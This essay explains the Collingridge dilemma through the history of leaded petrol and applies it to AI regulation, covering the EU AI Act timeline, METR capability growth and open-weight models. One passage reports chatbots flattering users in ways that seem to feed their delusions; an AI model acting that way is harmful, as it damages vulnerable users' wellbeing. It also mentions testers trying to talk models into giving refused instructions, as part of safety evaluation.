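# The Collingridge dilemma in AI regulation and the design of the UK, US and Singapore AI safety institutes

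## What is the Collingridge dilemma?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so much has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Britain, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Governments now face it with artificial intelligence, and since 2023 the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore have each set up a state body to test advanced AI systems and learn about their effects early.

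Collingridge wrote that by the time a technology's consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology policy have repeated the passage for decades, but *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that they cite it far more often than they engage with the arguments behind it.

According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it does or will do harm and are able to change it to prevent that harm. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the drain on oil reserves. Those effects are well known today, but changing the car now would mean changing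 a great deal else.

The information problem is the first half of the dilemma. Collingridge claimed that people do not know enough about a young technology to "warrant" controlling it, because a restriction has definite drawbacks now and the harm it would prevent is still a guess. This is a weaker and more believable claim than that they know nothing about it. Part of the difficulty is that a technology's uses change over time. Sollie's *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* gives two examples. Alexander Graham Bell designed the telephone for commercial use and could not imagine people using it privately, and ARPANET, a closed network for academic and military data, grew into the internet.

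The second half of the dilemma is the power problem. By the time a harm is clear, the technology has gained supporters with an interest in keeping it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* mainly emphasizes these supporters. Collingridge put more emphasis on what he called entrenchment, the process by which other technologies, firms and habits come to depend on a technology, so that nobody can change it without changing them too. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. They also rightly complain that he never says exactly what counts as "early" and "late". In the case that follows, the late stage began well before the evidence was available.

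### Lead in petrol

Collingridge knew this case well because he had supervised McEvoy's doctoral thesis on it, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), a year before his book came out.

Leaded petrol was developed to stop engines from "knocking". A petrol engine performs better the more it compresses the mixture of fuel and air before the spark ignites it, but at high compression the mixture can ignite too soon and cause a knock, as Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, working for General Motors, found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead prevented this. General Motors, Standard Oil and the chemical company DuPont formed the Ethyl Corporation to make the compound, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and 1924.

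Much was already knowable. Physicians had written about lead's effect on the mind since the first century. Needleman and Gee record in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General then wrote to the chairman of General Motors that lead poisoning often builds up from tiny daily doses. Midgley conceded in reply that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but asserted that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

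In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days after handling tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that indicated no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and under the contract the drafts went to the Ethyl Corporation for comment and approval. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, said the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. At a one-day federal hearing in 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, described the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book. He predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the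 public or the government noticed.

Lead fits the first half of the dilemma awkwardly, because experts did foresee the harm. They lacked measurements of how much lead would collect in the air of a city full of cars, and of what a small daily dose does to a child over years. The firms selling the product controlled most of the means of finding out. Henderson turned down an invitation from General Motors to study the compound and called for an unbiased investigation, after which the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil ended their contracts with him. Needleman and Gee report that hardly anyone did independent research for several decades. In 1925 Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead, had laid down a rule that Nriagu, in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes as a sharp line between conjecture and hard facts about the results of exposure. Under that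 rule the lead industry regulated itself. Collingridge saw a general hazard here, the domination of a field by a few experts, which Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe problem". The information problem therefore depends partly on who does the testing and who pays for it, since some ignorance about a new technology persists because nobody independent is studying it.

Meanwhile eng​ines and refineries came to depend on lead. Engine makers could design for higher compression because the fuel allowed it, and their cars then needed that fuel. Refiners could reach the required quality by adding a little lead instead of processing the fuel further. McEvoy therefore had to treat refineries and engines as a single system, because taking lead out at one end changes what the other end requires. To compare Britain's options, he had to examine how much crude oil refiners would need to make lead-free petrol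 and whether drivers could fit exhaust traps instead. The lead industry also had a large stake, since anti-knock compounds took about 262,000 of the 1.33 million tons of lead that the United States used in 1968, roughly a fifth. By the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe.

Leaded petrol was not inevitable in 1923. Alcohol prevented engine knock equally well, and experts judged it cleaner, though it promised the companies much less profit. The historical paper *ETHYL* reports that the General Motors researchers first wanted leaded petrol to establish a high-compression engine that would run efficiently on alcohol once oil ran short. Yet in 1925 they told the government that leaded petrol had no alternative. This was false at the time, but it became slightly less so with each new refinery and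 car.

When McEvoy wrote, more than fifty years after leaded petrol first went on sale, there was still no proof that it caused harm. Kehoe had put the danger line at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood, and typical city dwellers in Britain had between 10 and 25. He argued that such levels were safe because Mexican villagers far from any industrial source had levels not much lower. The geochemist Clair Patterson answered that the natural level ought to be about 0.2, which would make the whole urban population heavily contaminated. McEvoy judged that the evidence could not settle the matter. He could estimate the cost of removing lead with reasonable accuracy, but could put no value on the benefit. He therefore calculated what each measure would cost per microgram reduction in people's blood lead, and left politicians to decide whether that was an acceptable insurance premium.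 Control over leaded petrol had slipped away without bringing the knowledge that Collingridge's formula suggests would have arrived by then.

Later research contradicted Kehoe. Scientists now associate lead with damage to the nervous system at 5 micrograms and below, and they know of no level that is safe for the developing brain. The United States and then Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning, and most other countries had followed by 2012. Children's blood lead levels fell quickly after the lead was removed. The engineering change was therefore feasible all along, and entrenchment did the most harm by delaying it. The damage to children is mostly permanent, and lead concentrations in soils and sediments remain high.

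*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial countries have controlled many hazards better than the strictest reading of Collingridge implies, above all where a new product does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant. Regulators did clean up cars, for example, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The article adds that this approach works only if the environment can tolerate the delay. Lead met that condition only partly. The dilemma is best treated as a strong tendency, which is weaker when the harm is familiar and people can undo more of it.

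### Two neighbouring ideas

Writers often conflate the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the observation that law changes more slowly than technology. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats the two as one issue of timing, citing cryptocurrencies, which spread within a decade while collective decisions about them had barely begun. The two overlap, but faster lawmaking would solve only the pacing problem. New York acted promptly in 1924, when it knew of the deaths of factory workers but had no measurements of what drivers and pedestrians were breathing. Acting faster would not have provided those measurements. Speed would not have solved the other half of the dilemma either, since a parliament that banned leaded petrol overnight in 1975 would still have had to deal with the existing refineries and cars.

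Unlike the dilemma, which describes why deciding is hard, the precautionary principle is a rule for deciding. In the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Henderson held a much stricter version in the 1920s, that nobody should introduce tetraethyl lead for general use until there was absolute proof that it posed no danger to the public. Kehoe's rule put the burden of proof on the other side. Under the precautionary principle, people respond to the information problem by acting without the information. That would have been right for lead, partly because a good substitute existed. The principle gives much less guidance about what to restrict, and for how long, when there is no substitute or the feared harm is vague. Collingridge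 instead advised preferring decisions that people can reverse quickly and cheaply.

### The terms needed for AI

The AI systems at issue are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the program on very large amounts of text and other data. Because the developer does not write the model's abilities line by line, even the developer has to find out after training what the model can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier now can be ordinary a year later.

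Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers send requests to it, so they can later restrict, alter or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download and run this "open-weight" model, and nobody can recall it. This choice affects the power problem because publishing the weights gives up a means of control immediately, before the model has become entrenched.

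An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might give the model a series of hacking problems and count how many it solves, or spend days trying to persuade it to give instructions that it should refuse to give. Evaluations address the information problem but not, by themselves, the power problem, because nobody has to act on a worrying result unless a law or agreement requires it.

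In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. Testing at this stage is attractive because the model exists and can be measured, but the public does not yet rely on it. Leaded petrol was at a similar stage in 1922, when the compound existed but was not yet on sale. The Bureau of Mines published its results in 1924, after sales had begun.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without any power to regulate. It gives a government its own researchers, who can check a developer's account of a model against their own results. It generally relies on voluntary access, which means the developer agrees to let it test a model and may withdraw permission.

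## How did Collingridge propose to escape the dilemma, and what do his critics say?

Collingridge thought that people choosing a new technology cannot know enough to be sure of choosing well. He therefore advised them to prefer decisions they could quickly recognize as wrong and cheaply reverse, rather than try to forecast better.

Croy reconstructs how Collingridge reached this view. Most attempts to solve the dilemma had tackled the information problem by trying to predict a young technology's effects more accurately. One method was Bayesian decision theory, in which a decision-maker lists each option's possible outcomes, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. This suits an insurer with records of thousands of house fires. Collingridge thought it unsuitable for new technologies, because people can't list all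 the outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. A planner in 1908, for example, would not have listed smog from cars. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk, where people know the odds.

Collingridge took his underlying philosophy from Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory true and can only expose it to tests that it might fail. Collingridge applied this to decisions. Nobody can prove in advance that a decision is right, so a sensible decision-maker keeps looking for signs that it is wrong. He was arguing against what he called the "justificationist" school, for whom a decision is rational only if somebody can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling argue that, in practice, this standard puts decision-makers under pressure to play down whatever they don't know.

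### What makes a decision easy to correct

A decision is correctable, by Collingridge's definition, when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and does only limited damage, which people can put right quickly and at little expense. His own word was "corrigibility", but AI researchers now use that word for something else. He set out three related criteria:

- **Controllability** is a property of a system. A system is easy to control when its operator can respond to an error in a short time and loses little performance in the meantime. The "control cost" is the cost of applying the remedy.
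- **Flexibility** means keeping other options open, so that nobody has to rely on a single technology.
- **Insensitivity to error** compares the final result of a mistaken choice with that of the correct one. It is high when people can find and remedy the mistake quickly and it makes little difference to the final pay-off.

Collingridge regarded correctability, controllability and flexibility as different names for the same skill. He admitted that they usually cost money. When nobody can estimate the cost of control in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them.

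Suppose a city must choose between one large power station and ten small ones. The figures below are invented and are given in millions of pounds over twenty years.

| | One large station | Ten small stations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the choice is sound | 1,000 | 900 |
| Loss per year while a mistake lasts | 100 | 50 |
| Years to discover and remedy the mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Control cost | 400 | 50 |
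| Total cost of the mistake | 1,200 | 150 |
| Final result if the choice is mistaken | −200 | 750 |

If *p* is the probability of a mistake, the large station is worth 1,000 − 1,200*p* on average, in £ million, and the small ones are worth 900 − 150*p*. A planner who puts *p* at 5% would build the large station, because it is worth £940 million on average and the small ones about £893 million. But the ranking reverses once *p* passes about 9.5%, and under ignorance the planner has no good grounds for saying 5% rather than 15%. Choosing the small stations is like buying insurance, since the city gives up £100 million if all goes well and is £950 million better off if there is a mistake. Collingridge would therefore choose them, even though the planner's own figures give them the lower expected benefit.

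### What makes a technology hard to change

Besides entrenchment, Collingridge identified other obstacles, including what he called the "hedging circle", which he found in energy planning. Planners fear a shortage of electricity, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. Demand grows as forecast, and the planners build again. Because they consider only the consequences of supplying too little, expansion always looks safer to them than energy efficiency or small local generators.

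Competition can also narrow the choice, when firms or countries become so sure of one path that they compete only to move along it faster and nobody explores the alternatives. Experts add to the problem when they protect a favoured technology from criticism. Collingridge blamed this partly on unequal funding, which gives some interests far more expertise than others, and partly on official secrecy. He did not mind scientists acting as advocates. He expected experts to disagree and wanted institutions that could use their disagreement.

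The last obstacle is scale. Collingridge's signs of it were long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He used them to assess prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Large units may be cheaper to run when all goes well, but mistakes with them are slow and expensive to correct.

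Based on this list, he advised governments to keep several options open, avoid heavily subsidising a favourite, and keep monitoring technologies even after they become entrenched. He drew heavily on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small changes to the status quo, with the affected parties continually adjusting to one another. Collingridge even said that people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps.

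### How much correctability is worth paying for?

Croy makes the most damaging objection to this remedy. Correctability costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. The right amount depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of an error and the time needed to correct it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, for the same reason that nobody could have predicted the pollution. Collingridge's advice therefore seems to need the kind of forecast that he ruled out.

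Some mistakes are also too rare or trivial to be worth guarding against, and sometimes speed matters more, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy makes a similar criticism of flexibility, arguing that every decision closes some options and opens others, so just counting them doesn't help. People want to keep the desirable options open, and they need some foresight to tell which those are.

Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. He was partly right, since a city can learn from the plans how long a power station will take to build and how much capital it will tie up, and can rank the options by flexibility. But the city cannot tell from the ranking how much to pay for flexibility. If the small stations in the example yielded only £500 million when all went well, they would be worth choosing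 only if the chance of a mistake were above about 48%. Croy is right that the choice depends on some prediction, although a rough one may be enough. The city needs to know whether the chance of a mistake is above or below a threshold, which is much easier than forecasting everything that might happen.

Croy proposes a more modest rule, that the options under development should always include some that are correctable. This is easier to defend than Collingridge's rule because it doesn't require every project to build in flexibility that it may never need.

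### Is it really a dilemma?

A true dilemma leaves only two choices, both bad. Croy argues that most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could foresee its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. Sollie also concludes that the problem of control is not a dilemma.

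This is logically correct, since knowledge and control both come in degrees and nothing guarantees that one is absent whenever the other is present. But it helps only if there is a period in which people know enough to act and can still do so without too much difficulty. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a reason to doubt that such a period will appear on its own. A technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and these same processes make it hard to change. Leaded petrol, for example, was entrenched decades before the evidence was settled. The argument from degrees therefore shows that escaping the dilemma is difficult rather than impossible. People can lengthen the period between ignorance and entrenchment by learning sooner, as governments now try to do by testing AI models, or by keeping technologies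 easy to change for longer, as Collingridge advised.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt object to three assumptions about innovation behind the dilemma, concerning time, knowledge and power. The first is that a technology moves along a line from science to the market, with an early stage and a late one. The second is that useful knowledge means predicting factual consequences. The third is that control comes from outside, from politicians for example, much as an engineer adjusts a machine. They think none of these assumptions fits modern research, in which practical purposes shape even basic science. They suggest that people who assess technology can examine researchers' current intentions instead of trying to predict consequences, and should treat researchers as participants with some control of their own.

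Examining intentions helps when the purpose itself is objectionable, but much less with side effects. The General Motors researchers wanted to stop engines from knocking, and nobody could have learned from that aim what lead would do to children. The point about power is stronger, because developers can change a design long before a parliament can pass a law. But General Motors also had a financial reason to prefer lead to alcohol, so control by developers can't simply replace outside control.

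Liebert and Schmidt are friendlier to Collingridge than this suggests. They note that he criticised the dilemma himself, and DRZE's *Collingridge dilemma*, a short reading list from a German bioethics centre, describes their paper as a defence of his approach. But they warn that people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. That would follow if every technology had to meet the criteria, but they work better for comparing options, and a new technology that can start small does well in the comparison. The warning is fair for projects that cannot be built in small steps, since Collingridge said to avoid those.

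### Who gets to correct the mistake?

Collingridge wrote about what "we" should do but did not specify who would do it. Genus and Stirling regard this as the largest gap in his work. He wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but never explained how to identify them beforehand, involve them, or give them influence when other parties are much more powerful. He mostly analysed cases in which such people were missing.

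Collingridge came closest to an answer when he argued that learning by trial and error needs "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". A veto would protect people from a harmful new scheme, but it would also protect an established industry from change. If the makers of lead additives had held a veto in the 1970s, leaded petrol would probably have stayed on sale. Giving each group a veto could therefore make the power problem worse.

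Collingridge's criteria are still useful to outsiders because, as Genus and Stirling observe, they concern qualities that people can see in a technology now, such as openness and reversibility, rather than its predicted results. A residents' group can find out how long a power station takes to build and who will pay if nobody needs it, even if it can't check an energy company's forecast of demand for 2050. The criteria give such a group better questions to ask, but nobody has to answer them.

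Genus and Stirling also see a difficulty in relying on small steps for problems that require large and urgent change, such as climate change. They accept that small steps can add up to a transformation, but they think this only partly resolves the tension. The limit is real, because a cautious series of small trials is a poor response to a harm that grows while the trials go on.

### Does the dilemma invite early control?

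Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, criticises the dilemma in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018). He calls it little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, with the implied solution of controlling new technologies in advance, while they are still manageable. He thinks many scholars of technology use the dilemma to support the precautionary principle under gentler names such as "anticipatory governance", and that few of them provide a detailed plan.

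This account of Collingridge is wrong. He wanted people to choose technologies that would still be easy to change later, whereas a general policy of early restriction would ignore the information problem. But Thierer's mistake is understandable given how others have used the dilemma. Genus and Stirling studied writing on "responsible innovation", a movement that asks researchers and funders to think ahead about effects and consult the public. They found that writers in this movement often cite the dilemma as a reason to consult people early. Some mention correctability, but they tend to leave out the hedging circle, competition, the dogmatism of experts and the problems of scale. Readers who learn about the dilemma without Collingridge's remedy can easily assume that the remedy was early control.

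Thierer concludes by expecting society to adapt and "muddle through". Lindblom had used that phrase in the title of his best-known article, so Thierer and Collingridge both end up close to Lindblom, but they disagree about what muddling through requires. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, quotes Thierer's principle of "permissionless innovation", which holds that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that any problems "can be addressed later". The power problem is the reason to doubt that problems can be addressed later.

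Thierer's case about the harm done by early rules is stronger. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) he argues that restrictions imposed in advance raise barriers to entry and compliance costs, and that the losses from inaction are real even though they are hard to measure. The magazine Reason makes the same case about AI, drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In 1988 Wildavsky criticised "trial without error", the demand that people know how something will turn out before they try it. He pointed out that existing hazards go on doing harm if nobody tries anything new. Reason's examples of what AI might improve include new medicines and diagnostics. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that overly strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight. Among legal scholars, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the instinct to legislate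 goes further than its justification more often than not.

These are good reasons not to regulate on a guess, but they don't show that governments should wait. Dotson points out that Wildavsky wanted trials with errors small and few enough for people to learn from, along with reasonable efforts to avoid foreseeable harms, rather than no intervention at all. This is very close to Collingridge's position. Dotson also rejects the idea that the only choices are unrestricted innovation and no change at all, and asks who bears the burden of adapting. Workers who lose their jobs to automation, or who sort toxic electronic waste in poor countries, may not share in the benefits that make the experiment look worthwhile to others.

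Collingridge's test of how easily a decision can be corrected applies to regulations as much as to technologies. A rule that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it is easier to correct than a permanent ban. Permission can be just as hard to correct as a ban. If regulators let a developer publish a model's weights, for example, they cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. A general presumption for or against early rules does not account for these differences.

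*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Thierer's submission to a working group of the US House of Representatives, calls for a pause on new AI rules while people learn more about the technology. Under Collingridge's criteria, the proposal would be reasonable if independent researchers gathered evidence during the pause and lawmakers could still act without great difficulty or expense when it ended. Leaded petrol in effect had a learning period of several decades, but almost no independent research was done during that time.

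## Why is AI hard to regulate in time?

AI makes both halves of the Collingridge dilemma worse. People discover much of what a general-purpose model can do, and most of how it will be used, only after its release. By then it may have millions of users, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw it. The European Union moved earlier than most governments but still took more than five years to go from a draft law to enforcement powers over the most capable models.

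### Uses that people find after release

A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use, whereas a regulator assessing tetraethyl lead in 1922 had one main use to consider. The same model can draft a contract, tutor a child, keep a lonely person company or search a bank's software for flaws. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody can know all the settings in which people will use such a model. A developer therefore could not comply with a law that made it responsible for the risks in each setting.

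People have a poor record of predicting a technology's side effects. In 1906 a Royal Commission studied the dangers of motor cars in Britain and decided that the main one was dust, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman recounts in *From Ethics to Law* (2023). In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published predictions about AI for the following five years. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that he was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. They add that chatbot companions and "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions, surprised most observers, while the expected manipulation of elections has not happened.

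*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites a faked recording of a candidate that spread widely during Slovakia's 2023 election, though its spread doesn't prove that it changed the result. Still, some effects of AI are hard to foresee. A developer can measure a model's skill at hacking before release, but no laboratory test would have shown how lonely users would come to treat a chatbot.

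### Abilities that nobody designed

When developers train a larger model on more data, they can expect it to predict text more accurately, but they often can't say which new tasks it will be able to do. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks this sets AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies and justifies extraordinary measures, such as banning a company from selling a model.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) with the history of software security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders used the same tools, had better access to the systems they were testing, and ended up with stronger protection. In the early years of internet attacks, though, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The precedent is reassuring about abilities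 that defenders recognise and can use themselves, but much less so about abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

### What developers know and governments don't

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an article for the website Just Security, Chesterman describes how AI research has moved out of public hands. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. Private investment in AI was eighteen times higher in 2022 than in 2013. The US government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent that much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. When Chesterman wrote, about 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier.

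The lead industry had a similar advantage, but an independent chemist could buy leaded petrol and analyse it. A government scientist can question a closed model, as any customer can, but needs the developer's agreement or a law that compels access, as EU law now can, to see its weights, its training data or an unreleased version. Legislators are even further behind. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said in 2023 that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" (quoted in Bremmer and Suleyman, *The AI power paradox*, 2023).

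### Releases that nobody can undo

Chesterman notes that people who wait to control a technology risk acting too late. This risk applies to open-weight models because a ban could stop law-abiding firms from using one but could not bring back copies already downloaded.

Governments could instead forbid developers to publish their most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would work for long. Control of nuclear weapons depends on enriched uranium being hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To enforce the ban, governments would have to license models and restrict open weights, and they might demand more powers as AI became more capable. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software in this way, but court rulings and policy changes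 undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

Secrecy also makes regulators' work harder. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Publishing the weights eases this information problem by letting outsiders study a model closely, but it permanently gives up control of the model, so neither choice helps with both halves of the dilemma.

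### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, required checks before sale for high-risk ones, such as hiring software, and left low-risk uses alone. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because its users decide what it is for. It reached 100 million users in less than two months. Officials had already discussed general-purpose systems, but the subject now became central, and legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models to a draft that was about two years old.

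| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament passes its version of the draft |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text with rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |
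| December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk duties begin, after a postponement |

Eguiluz and colleagues present the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to allow innovation. Their best evidence is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests an AI system under official supervision before selling it. The authority can halt the trial if it finds a serious danger, and a firm that keeps to the agreed plan doesn't risk a fine. Spain has already opened one. Collingridge would probably have approved of sandboxes for products with a definite purpose, since mistakes are found while they are still easy to fix. Sandboxes are much less useful for a general-purpose model whose uses appear after release.

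The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those duties to the two later dates and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission had proposed it only about eight months earlier. So the EU can change its AI law fairly quickly, at least to relax a deadline or to ban a use whose harm is already plain. Writing the first rules, while the technology was still changing, took far longer.

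### How far models advance in the meantime

To measure progress, METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

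If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the enforcement powers start 731 days later, on 2 August 2026. With a doubling time of four months, or 122 days, the horizon would double about six times in that period, growing by a factor of 2^6, or 64. If the best model could manage a one-hour task at the start, the best model at the end would manage a 64-hour task.

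| Interval | Growth if doubling takes 196 days | 122 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force to enforcement (731 days) | 13 times | 64 times | about 300 times |
| Postponement of the main high-risk duties, August 2026 to December 2027 (487 days) | 6 times | 16 times | 44 times |

About 1,929 days separate the proposal in April 2021 from enforcement in August 2026. Only the long-run rate suits this interval, because the faster rates describe recent years. At that rate, the interval contains nearly ten doublings, or growth by a factor of about 900.

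These figures assume steady exponential growth within each interval. The row on the postponement also projects the trend forward, and METR already considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it corrected some recent values downward by up to 20%. Still, individual measurements agree fairly well with the middle column. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Three years later, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, about 270 times as long. That is eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

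A model with a horizon 64 times longer isn't 64 times as dangerous, and some laws could last through many doublings, such as a duty to test models for dangerous abilities and report the results. But a rule that lists particular abilities, or assumes that a person checks each step of the work, could be out of date before it takes effect.

### Why states hesitate

Chesterman argues that most states worry more about regulating too much than too little. They fear that strict rules will drive research abroad. His example is the United States, whose researchers fell behind those elsewhere after it limited stem cell research in 2001. A small country is rational to be cautious about regulating, because it will probably have to follow rules that larger markets set. An international agreement would remove the fear of losing out, but states have cooperated badly on AI, as they have on climate change.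 Companies have the least interest in restraining AI, although they have the most power to do it.

He proposed an international AI agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, but admitted that the comparison was weak. Governments negotiated the atomic agency while people still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When he wrote, the AI Act was still in draft and he saw no comparable evidence of AI's destructive power. If he is right, governments may act together only after a disaster, when the power problem is at its worst.

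Chesterman thinks waiting to regulate is sometimes reasonable. He uses the term "masterly inactivity", from nineteenth-century British policy on Afghanistan, for watching a situation without intervening. He distinguishes governments that merely let events happen from those that monitor the market and work with firms on standards. The second approach can give governments time to develop a strategy. But in the meantime, judges shape the law through whichever disputes happen to reach them, after someone has already been harmed.

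Rivalry with China gives the United States another reason to hesitate over regulating AI. *Regulate or Compete?* traces the fear of losing technological leadership through American debates about privacy and breaking up large technology companies, and concludes that the country should set safeguards for AI even if they slow innovation. The federal government has mostly done the opposite. The administration that took office in 2025 revoked the previous president's order on AI safety, and its AI Action Plan warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban.

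Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that rivalry between states makes the dilemma worse. When states use export controls, subsidies and security reviews to get ahead of one another, they learn less from one another's attempts at regulation. This is plausible, because a country that sees a rival's rules as a competitive tactic is unlikely to study them for lessons. It matters for the information problem because different national rules could serve as trials for everyone.

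### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods improve quickly but expect society to change over decades. Before a new method affects the economy, firms have to build products with it, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, when owners redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Adoption is slower still where errors are dangerous. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand their trials only as fast as safety allowed. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects to take decades. If he is right, regulation is less urgent than METR's doubling times suggest, and regulators can learn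 from how people use AI before its place in the economy is fixed.

The evidence on how quickly consumers are adopting AI is mixed. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss the well-known figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months, because it includes curious people trying a free product, and note that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Growth later sped up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

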